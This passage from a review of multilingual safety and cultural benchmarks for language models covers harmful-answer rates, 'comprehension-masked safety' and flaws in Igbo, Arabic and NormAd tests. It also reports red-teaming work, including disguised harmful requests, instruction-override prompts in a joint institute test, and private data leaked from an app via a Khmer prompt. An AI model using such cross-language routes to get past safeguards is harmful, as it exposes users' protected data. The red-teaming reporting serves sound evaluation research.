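| Model | Harmful answers | Mistake noticed, short request | Mistake noticed, longer task |
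|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.8% | 90.4% | 68.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.9% | 87.9% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.1% | 87.9% | 60.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 30.6% | 83.9% | 25.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.4% | 92.5% | 76.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.1% | 84.9% | 64.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92.0% | 58.8% | 11.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 98.8% | 69.8% | 13.8% |

The team concludes that a model that is good at resisting harmful requests isn't always good at detecting cultural mistakes. Gemini 3.1 Pro detected the most mistakes but gave many harmful answers, while Grok gave fewer harmful answers but missed most of the mistakes.

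Across all ten models, the two abilities were still related. Models that gave fewer harmful answers tended to notice more mistakes, with a correlation of −.74. Among the seven closed models the correlation was only −.27, but with so few models the true value could be anywhere from about −.85 to .6. The data support only the conclusion that a developer shouldn't assume a model that does well on one part will do well on the other.

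The harmful requests may also be unfair to some companies, because the team kept only disguised requests that had worked on GPT-4.1, GPT-5 nano or Gemini 2.5 Flash. As with MultiNRC's filter, this probably makes newer OpenAI and Google models look worse than they would on unfiltered requests. It is less likely to explain the results of the Llama and Mistral models, which weren't used in the filter.

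Grok's cultural score seems to reflect which mistakes it points out more than which ones it can recognize. It pointed out 83.9% of the mistakes in short requests, about as many as GPT-5.4, but only 25.4% in longer tasks. A user about to give chrysanthemums as a thank-you gift in France, where they signify death, needs the warning either way. However, the score doesn't penalize unnecessary warnings, so a model that commented on every gift and color would score well even though it would be tiresome to use.

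The language of the questions seems to matter less than one might expect. When the team asked about seven of the countries in English, the average score stayed at 47.5%. A model built for a particular country doesn't necessarily score well on that country's scenarios. The Korean model EXAONE noticed 30% of the mistakes in the Korean scenarios, while Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed 89%.

An English test can still be misleading about a model's safety. Grok gave harmful answers to 3.1% of the American requests and 48.2% of the Spanish ones. The requests differ between countries, so some of this gap may come from differences in difficulty. But a developer who tested only in English would have had no reason to test further.

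### Models that look safe because they don't understand

A model that misunderstands a harmful request usually can't help with it. If a test counts only harmful answers, such a model looks safe. *XL-SafetyBench* therefore also counts irrelevant and incoherent replies, separately from refusals. Here are the results for four of the 27 models built for particular countries:

| Model | Country | Harmful | Irrelevant or incoherent | Refused |
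|---|---|---|---|---|
| CroissantLLM | France | 8.0% | 62.9% | 29.1% |
| Param2-17B | India | 24.2% | 72.7% | 3.1% |
| Sarvam-105B | India | 34.7% | 1.6% | 63.7% |
| EXAONE-236B | South Korea | 45.6% | 3.6% | 50.8% |

Param2 gave harmful answers to 24.2% of the requests, a smaller share than Sarvam, but it gave relevant replies to only 27.3%. So 89% of its relevant replies were harmful, compared with 35% for Sarvam. If Param2's developers improved its Hindi and changed nothing else, it might well become much more dangerous.

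The team calls this "comprehension-masked safety". Across the 27 models, the shares of harmful and irrelevant answers had a correlation of −.81. Part of that correlation is arithmetic, because a reply can't be both. The pattern also has exceptions, such as Sarvam. Of the seven local models with less than 35% harmful answers, four gave more irrelevant replies than refusals.

The safety institutes found a harmless example in French. A model that was supposed to avoid discussing space travel passed because it misread a question about a moon landing as one about the world's largest country.

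### The safety institutes' joint test

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* describes a joint exercise that government institutes ran in early 2025. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, copyright and other intellectual property, violent crime, other crime, and attempts to override a model's instructions.

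The institutes created most of the test by machine-translating more than 6,000 prompts and having native speakers check the output. Some of the privacy prompts came from a Japanese dataset, so the Telugu version includes a question about the family of a man in Yokohama. A translated test can therefore be foreign to its users even when the source material isn't Western. The institutes recommend adapting prompts to each culture instead of translating them literally.

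Human annotators found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's, averaged over languages, but the report doesn't identify which model got which score. Results in other languages were generally slightly worse than in English, within about 10–15%, except on privacy, where English was up to 14% below the best other language.

A language model also judged every answer, and in six of the ten languages its labels differed from the human ones on more than 5% of answers. The disagreement rate was highest in Japanese (18.9%), followed by Telugu (15.0%) and Mandarin (10.6%). The most common disagreement occurred when the model accepted an answer that began with a warning but then gave harmful help.

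In the Japanese results, the judge and the annotators agreed about the acceptability of 93% of 800 answers to one set of prompts, but a judge that accepted every answer would have agreed with the annotators 86% of the time. The annotators found 111 answers unacceptable, and the judge flagged only 52 of them, so it would have put the share of unacceptable answers at 6.5% instead of 13.9%.

These numbers give a Cohen's kappa of about .60. Across seven countries, GPT-5.2, the judge for *XL-SafetyBench*, agreed with native speakers on 82.9% of answers to harmful requests (kappa .66) and 87.6% of answers to cultural ones (kappa .75). It may make different mistakes, but a judge with a kappa of this size could still miss half of the harmful answers.

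The joint test may even have overstated agreement, because the annotators could see the judge's verdicts. Most languages also had few annotators. The four people who reviewed the Korean answers often disagreed, and some changed their minds on a second reading.

Local customs affected the judge too. Refusals in Farsi often begin with an explanation because a blunt "no" can seem impolite, and the judge missed refusals that came later in a response. It also missed a Swahili refusal that began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't"). It accepted an English story about a man named Caleb who defends his town with illegal ammunition, but rejected a Farsi version whose hero has an Afghan name. One pair of stories can't show whether the name, the language or some other detail caused the difference.

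### Singapore's red-teaming challenge

In red teaming, people look for a system's failures. For a red-teaming challenge in late 2024, IMDA and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence brought 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology from nine Asian countries to Singapore. Another 308 people took part online. They looked for cultural bias in four models, in English and in regional languages, using everyday requests rather than prompts designed to trick the models.

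The experts first decided which biases mattered most in their own countries, starting from a list based on BBQ, a bias test written for the United States. Indian participants put caste first, and five of the nine countries put bias against people from particular regions in their top three. BBQ covers neither. In Vietnam, the concern about age was bias against the young. This is stronger evidence for local authors than the scores in *XL-SafetyBench*, because even a good translation of BBQ would have left these subjects out.

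During the in-person event, participants flagged 2,209 answers as biased. Annotators confirmed 67.2% of those in regional languages and 49.2% of those in English. IMDA takes this as a sign that safeguards are weaker outside English, but warns that participants' language skills may have influenced the result.

The percentages measure how often an annotator agreed with a participant, not how often the models were biased. Staff connected with IMDA scored the English answers, while an annotator from each country scored the regional ones. A Singaporean could easily miss a slight against people from a particular Korean province. Having the same bilingual annotators score both sets would show how much of the gap comes from the models.

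Local experts can also disagree about what counts as harm. A model suggested cities in Bihar to a man from that Indian state who wanted to find a partner, and a participant flagged this as biased, but IMDA points out that many Indians look for a partner from their own region. Other prompts forced a model to choose between two groups, and it may simply have picked the one named first.

The next round, described in IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), had more than 80 participants from 14 countries and tested whether apps built on language models leak private data. One participant needed over an hour to get protected information out of an app in English but succeeded immediately in Khmer. This is a single case, and practice may have helped if the English attempt came first. Still, the protected information was the same in both languages, so finding this weakness required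 knowledge of Khmer but not of Cambodian culture.

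## Do correct answers show that a model understands a culture?

A model could know that *mbao* means twenty shillings in Nairobi and still write to a Kenyan employer in a tone that no Kenyan would use. Yet tests of local knowledge have names like CulturalBench, which suggest that they measure more than facts. Critics doubt the construct validity of cultural benchmarks, which is how well they measure what their names suggest. They argue that the questions are trivia, that countries are treated as cultures, that multiple choice distorts what models can do, and that some labels don't mean what they appear to mean.

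### Trivia and manners

AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, sort 20 handpicked benchmarks by what they treat culture as:

- knowledge, such as foods and holidays,
- preference, meaning values and moral attitudes, often taken from surveys,
- dynamics, or how people speak and act in a particular situation,
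- bias, meaning stereotypes about groups.

Most well-known tests treat culture as knowledge or preference, but the team argues that anthropologists see it as something people do, dispute and change. The team's categories are loose. It classifies BLEnD as testing both knowledge and dynamics, although a question about preschool snacks seems to test only knowledge.

The team also looked for six recurring faults. Its table has 21 entries rather than 20, and marks them as follows:

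| Fault | Entries marked |
|---|---|
| Material that mostly reflects Western, urban internet users | 20 |
| A few annotators stand for a whole group | 16 |
| Moral judgment reduced to survey scales | 7 |
| Countries treated as cultures | 6 |
| Majority answers treated as consensus | 6 |
| Questions stripped of their context | 4 |

Some of these marks are debatable. BLEnD is among the 20 in the first row, although people from each country supplied its answers. The text criticizes BBQ, the American bias test, for leaving out social history, but the table doesn't mark it for missing context.

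Cha and colleagues (2025) argue in *Culture is Everywhere* that culture also affects tasks that nobody labels cultural. In Korea, an email to a superior often opens with a remark about the season or the weather. If a chatbot tells a Korean user "Good question!" in informal speech, the grammar is right but the level of politeness may be wrong. The paper quotes a Korean user who felt a bit offended when ChatGPT suddenly became informal. A test built from Korean exams would miss mistakes in both the email's opening and the chatbot's level of politeness.

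Both papers rely on examples and don't measure how often a model can describe a custom but fails to apply it. Other results suggest that this happens. On XL-SafetyBench, Grok 4.20 pointed out most cultural mistakes in short requests but few in longer tasks. Bagheri Nezhad cites work by Qiu and others in which AI agents showed much weaker cultural awareness while browsing the web than in simpler tests.

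The best defense of factual questions is that people can check the answers. A model that recommends a gift of four fish plates in Japan has made a mistake, however we define "understanding". A low score on sound questions is therefore good evidence that a model lacks something, but a high score is weaker evidence that it will behave well. People can also check some kinds of manners. Korean verb endings show the level of politeness, so a reviewer could easily tell whether an email to a professor uses a suitable level.

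### Countries, majorities and dialects

In *Incorporating Diverse Perspectives in Cultural Alignment*, Wu, Chin and colleagues (2025) reviewed 105 benchmarks that test how well models fit particular cultures. Region made up 37.9% of the categories that the benchmarks used to define groups, and language 28.9%. They classed 102 of the 105 benchmarks (97.1%) as focused on the majority rather than on diversity within a group.

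*CultureMINE* (2026), a survey of datasets and methods, found that 72.8% of papers used language as their main stand-in for culture, 22.2% used a country or region, and 5% used something else. Grouping by language can merge very different places. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) puts Saudi Arabian, Iraqi and Jordanian culture under one label, "Arabic", so a score for that label can't show whether a model knows less about Iraq than about Saudi Arabia.

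BLEnD's multiple-choice questions and CulturalBench both take their answer keys from the most common replies, so they test what most people in a country know. Such a test can still be useful if its builders describe it that way. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends checking whether the group a benchmark averages over matches its builders' claim.

Some newer tests distinguish between varieties of the same language. *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (Al Kautsar, Almheiri and colleagues, 2026) presents 3,471 short dialogues about daily life in 13 Arab countries, each in both Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, and the country's dialect. A model must choose the culturally appropriate reply from three options. A GPT model drafted the dialogues from an earlier set of questions. Twenty-six native speakers then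 revised them, translated them into dialect and evened out the replies so that length or tone wouldn't give away the answer. The dataset cost about $10,000.

GPT-5, the best model on the multiple-choice task, did not do worse in dialect, although Al Kautsar and colleagues conclude that models do. It chose the right reply 94.3% of the time in Standard Arabic and 94.8% in dialect, while Google's small Gemma 2 9B fell from 67.1% to 60.9%. GPT-5 had more trouble with local content than with dialect. In Standard Arabic, it scored 90.8% on dialogues specific to one country and 96.6% on the rest.

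Writing in a dialect was harder than reading it. When the team asked GPT-5 to continue a dialogue in a country's dialect, a language-identification program recognized the right dialect in only 45.4% of GPT-5's replies. Some of these misses are probably the program's errors, since it also recognized only 71.8% of GPT-5's Standard Arabic replies as Standard Arabic. Even so, a multiple-choice score near 95% is little evidence that a model can converse in Moroccan dialect.

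This benchmark separates Morocco from Yemen but still gives each country one dialect and one right answer. BanglaVerse covers variation within a country by including five regional dialects of Bangladesh, and the Indian study does so by comparing customs across five regions.

*Hidden Consensus* (2026), a study of Malaysian judgments, points out that a model may know the relevant facts about a country but still follow only one dominant view of what is acceptable there. More detailed factual questions, such as which foods Malaysians eat at a particular festival, can't detect this. Benchmark builders would have to ask about a matter on which Malaysians disagree and check whether the model's answer includes more than one view.

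### The same Igbo questions with and without options

*Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the multiple-choice format affects results. Its benchmark has 296 questions about the Igbo, a people of southern Nigeria. One is about how a family interprets a kola nut that breaks into exactly five pieces. Each question is written in English and Igbo, once with four options and once without. The wrong options include Western habits, the customs of other ethnic groups and generalizations about Africa.

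Eight models wrote answers of two to four sentences to 59 of the questions, in three combinations of English and Igbo, and an Igbo linguist graded them. GPT-4o mini had chosen the right option 87.0% of the time on the same questions, but only 2.3% of its written answers were fully correct. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 97.2% with options and 26.0% without them. No other model scored above 4.5% without options.

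Blind guessing can't explain this gap, because correcting for it only lowers GPT-4o mini's 87% to about 83%. Uzor and colleagues conclude that multiple choice rewards pattern matching. The wrong options may have been too easy to reject, since even Llama 3.3 70B scored 99.0% in English. Giving models the options without the question, as in PoVisLE, would help show whether they were.

The open-ended scores also depend heavily on one strict grader, a linguist who gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for accuracy. Gemini averaged 0.531 over 177 answers. Since 26.0% of its answers were fully correct, only two can have earned 1 point. The linguist also gave every answer the same score for richness of detail as for accuracy, so the second score added no information. Uzor and colleagues acknowledge that having only one human grader makes their conclusions about these scores less certain.

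A stricter or more lenient grader would change the size of the gap, but probably not its direction. The open-ended format also separated the models more clearly. Gemini led GPT-4o mini by ten points when questions came with answer options, but in the open-ended format it gave about eleven times as many fully correct explanations. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may explain the kola nut much better.

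Multiple-choice tests can also underestimate a model's knowledge. OpenAI's small GPT-OSS 20B often used up its word limit on reasoning and returned a blank answer. These blank answers made up 60.5% of its multiple-choice responses and counted as wrong, so it couldn't score above 39.5%. When it did answer, with the options in their original order, it was right 97.0% of the time. Fixed options can also exclude a reasonable answer that the question writer didn't think of, a problem Bagheri Nezhad notes in discussing work by Kabir and colleagues.

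The Igbo study also tried to test knowledge of regional differences. Models answered the multiple-choice questions as someone from Imo or Ebonyi, two Igbo states, and each model's scores for the two states differed by at most 0.6 points. But the correct option was the same for both states, so the scores don't show whether a model can tell them apart.

### When the order of the options matters more than the country

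Some benchmarks test values instead of factual knowledge. They give a model questions from an international opinion survey and compare its answers with those of people in different countries. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested whether such results are stable. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three other models 180 survey questions, reversed the order of the options, and switched between asking for a number and asking for the full text of an answer.

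These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the survey, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about a third of a step on a four-point scale. A researcher who changed only the layout of the questions could therefore wrongly conclude that a model had moved from one country's values to another's.

Telling a model to answer as someone from a particular country didn't fix this. With a prompt from earlier research, the models' answers differed from people's answers by an average of 6.14 times as much as answers from people in different countries differed from one another. An automatically optimized prompt reduced this to 1.94 times, so another country's population was still a better guide to a country's opinions than a model imitating that country.

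Khan and colleagues also reexamined a finding that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. When they made it choose between people from two countries, it favored some countries. When they added a "no preference" option, it chose that option for every pair. They conclude that the apparent bias partly reflects the question format. But a model may have learned to choose the diplomatic answer when one is available, so the neutral answers don't prove it is unbiased.

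The study compares the models' shifts with differences between countries, not with how much people's answers change when someone reverses the options. It also concerns opinions, which have no correct answers. Factual tests are probably more stable, but in the Igbo study, shuffling the options still significantly lowered the scores of four of the eight models. Khan and colleagues write that their results don't make such evaluations fundamentally invalid. Benchmark builders can limit the problem by asking each question several times with the options in different orders.

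*Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) argues that comparing models with survey results is the wrong way to assess cultural alignment, and contrasts it with collecting questions that have agreed answers. Tests built from such questions are close to what critics of trivia want to move away from. Replacing factual questions with value surveys may avoid trivia, but it makes the results less stable.

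### A "Neither" that nobody could know

NormAd tests whether models can judge everyday manners in 75 countries. For each of 2,615 short stories, the model answers "Yes", "No" or "Neither" when asked whether a character's behavior is acceptable. Some prompts include a specific rule of etiquette, some include the country and a general value, and some include only the country.

In *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant*, Singh, Pathak and colleagues (2026) audited the 797 NormAd stories whose correct answer is "Neither". NormAd's creators made these by pairing a story with a rule from an unrelated group of cultures, so "Neither" means that the rule doesn't apply. The prompt doesn't explain this. In one story, a guest greets her host and thanks her before leaving, while the attached rule is about dressing neatly. When the prompt includes only the country, it omits the rule that makes "Neither" correct,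 so "Yes" is the sensible answer but counts as wrong.

The country named in the prompt doesn't help either. It is Peru in the corrected version of the dataset, although this story was based on Austria.

The team ran NormAd's original question on five small open models plus GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The table shows their average accuracy.

| Information in the prompt | All stories | "Yes" and "No" stories | "Neither" stories |
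|---|---|---|---|
| Specific rule | 78.4% | 92% | 47.0% |
| Country and general value | 61.2% | 82% | 14.1% |
| Country only | 54.6% | 76% | 4.8% |

The hidden rule can make a good model look mediocre. Gemini scored 65.3% when given only the country. It judged about 94% of the "Yes" and "No" stories correctly but none of the "Neither" stories. Since 30.5% of the stories are "Neither", a model that never chooses that answer can score at most 69.5%, so Gemini was close to the limit.

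The hidden rule explains only part of the drop in accuracy. Average accuracy was about 24 points lower when prompts gave only a country than when they gave a rule. The "Neither" stories accounted for roughly 13 of those points and the other stories for 11. Models without the rule were therefore also worse at judging behavior that the country's customs do cover, and judging that behavior is closer to what NormAd claims to measure.

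The team tried defining "Neither" in the prompt. When the prompt included the rule, the definition raised accuracy on the "Neither" stories from 47% to 80%. But a sentence with no real content raised it to 66%, so part of the gain came from signaling that models could choose "Neither". The definition also lowered accuracy on the other stories by 13 points. When the prompt gave only the country, the definition raised accuracy on the "Neither" stories by just 12 points, because the models still didn't have the rule.

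Singh, Pathak and colleagues recommend asking separately whether a rule applies and whether the behavior follows it. They scored each question with Youden's J:

J = share of positive cases identified + share of negative cases identified − 1

J is 1 for a perfect score and 0 for chance. When the prompts gave only the country instead of the full rule, J fell from .63 to .05 for whether the rule applies and from .88 to .53 for whether the behavior follows it. A model judging a rule it can't see should score near zero, so the .05 reflects the prompt rather than the models.

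Asking separate questions worked well for GPT-5.6 and Gemini but not for the small models. With the rule visible, Mistral 7B classified relevant rules as not applicable 55 points more often when the behavior broke them than when it followed them. It apparently confused breaking a rule with the rule being irrelevant.

The audit covers one benchmark and has no human scores for comparison, but its method is easy to reuse. Before publishing a low score as evidence that a model lacks cultural knowledge, benchmark builders can check whether a well-informed local person could work out the expected answer from the prompt alone.

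### What better tests would cost

Open-ended questions don't give away the answer, but someone has to grade the replies. Testing one more model on all 296 Igbo questions under the three language conditions would produce 888 explanations for an expert to read. A program can score the multiple-choice version with almost no effort.

A model judge would be much cheaper than an expert. Uzor and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash grade the other seven models' explanations and compared its scores with the linguist's. The scores agreed closely on language quality (weighted kappa of .83) but not on cultural accuracy (kappa below .12), where Gemini's were much higher. The second kappa may be low partly because the linguist gave nearly every answer zero. But Gemini had explained only 26% of the questions correctly, so it was poorly equipped to spot other models' mistakes.

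Al Kautsar and colleagues' Arabic results raise a similar concern. They used GPT-5 to rate translations into dialect on a scale of 1 to 5. It gave the native speakers' versions an average of 3.86 and its own 4.53. The native speakers were told to avoid literal translation, which may have cost them points for accuracy, but that wouldn't easily explain why GPT-5 also rated its own text higher for correct regional dialect. Oh and colleagues call this problem "epistemic circularity", because a judge applies its own cultural frame to the answers it grades.

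Model judges seem more dependable when people supply the knowledge needed for grading. On MSQA, where each question has one short reference answer, a newer Gemini model nearly always agreed with people. For longer explanations, benchmark builders could give the judge expert-written criteria like IndQA's, though the judge may still fail to credit a correct answer that the experts didn't foresee.

Realistic scenarios, such as the Korean email to a superior, can test whether a model uses what it knows. Benchmark builders could base them on real conversations, but a large share of the publicly available conversations come from people in the West. English accounts for 53.7% of the messages in WildChat, a large collection of chatbot conversations, and Zahra and colleagues found an even larger share of English in their Chatbot Arena sample. More factors can also affect the result of a scenario.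 If a model writes a bad email, the cause may be weak Korean, poor knowledge of office manners or a misreading of the request.

Both position papers also recommend that communities help design tests from the start, which can catch questions that make no sense locally. Uzor and colleagues point out that BLEnD includes a question about the main Thanksgiving dish in northern Nigeria, where people don't celebrate Thanksgiving. If each community chooses its own tasks, nobody can compare a Korean score directly with an Igbo one, but that is already difficult with locally written questions. Developers could still compare several models on the Igbo test.

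Bagheri Nezhad recommends keeping multiple-choice questions for comparability and adding open-ended questions and an analysis of the errors. A builder could test many models cheaply with the multiple-choice questions and have experts grade the open-ended answers of the few best.

Even when community members help build a benchmark, its builders must decide what to do when those members disagree. The Igbo team changed or removed questions on which native speakers couldn't agree. This produces a clear answer key, but AlKhamissi and colleagues want builders to record such disagreements as part of the culture. If Igbo speakers interpret a proverb in two ways, a benchmark could give full credit only to a model that explains both interpretations, but its graders would then need to know both.
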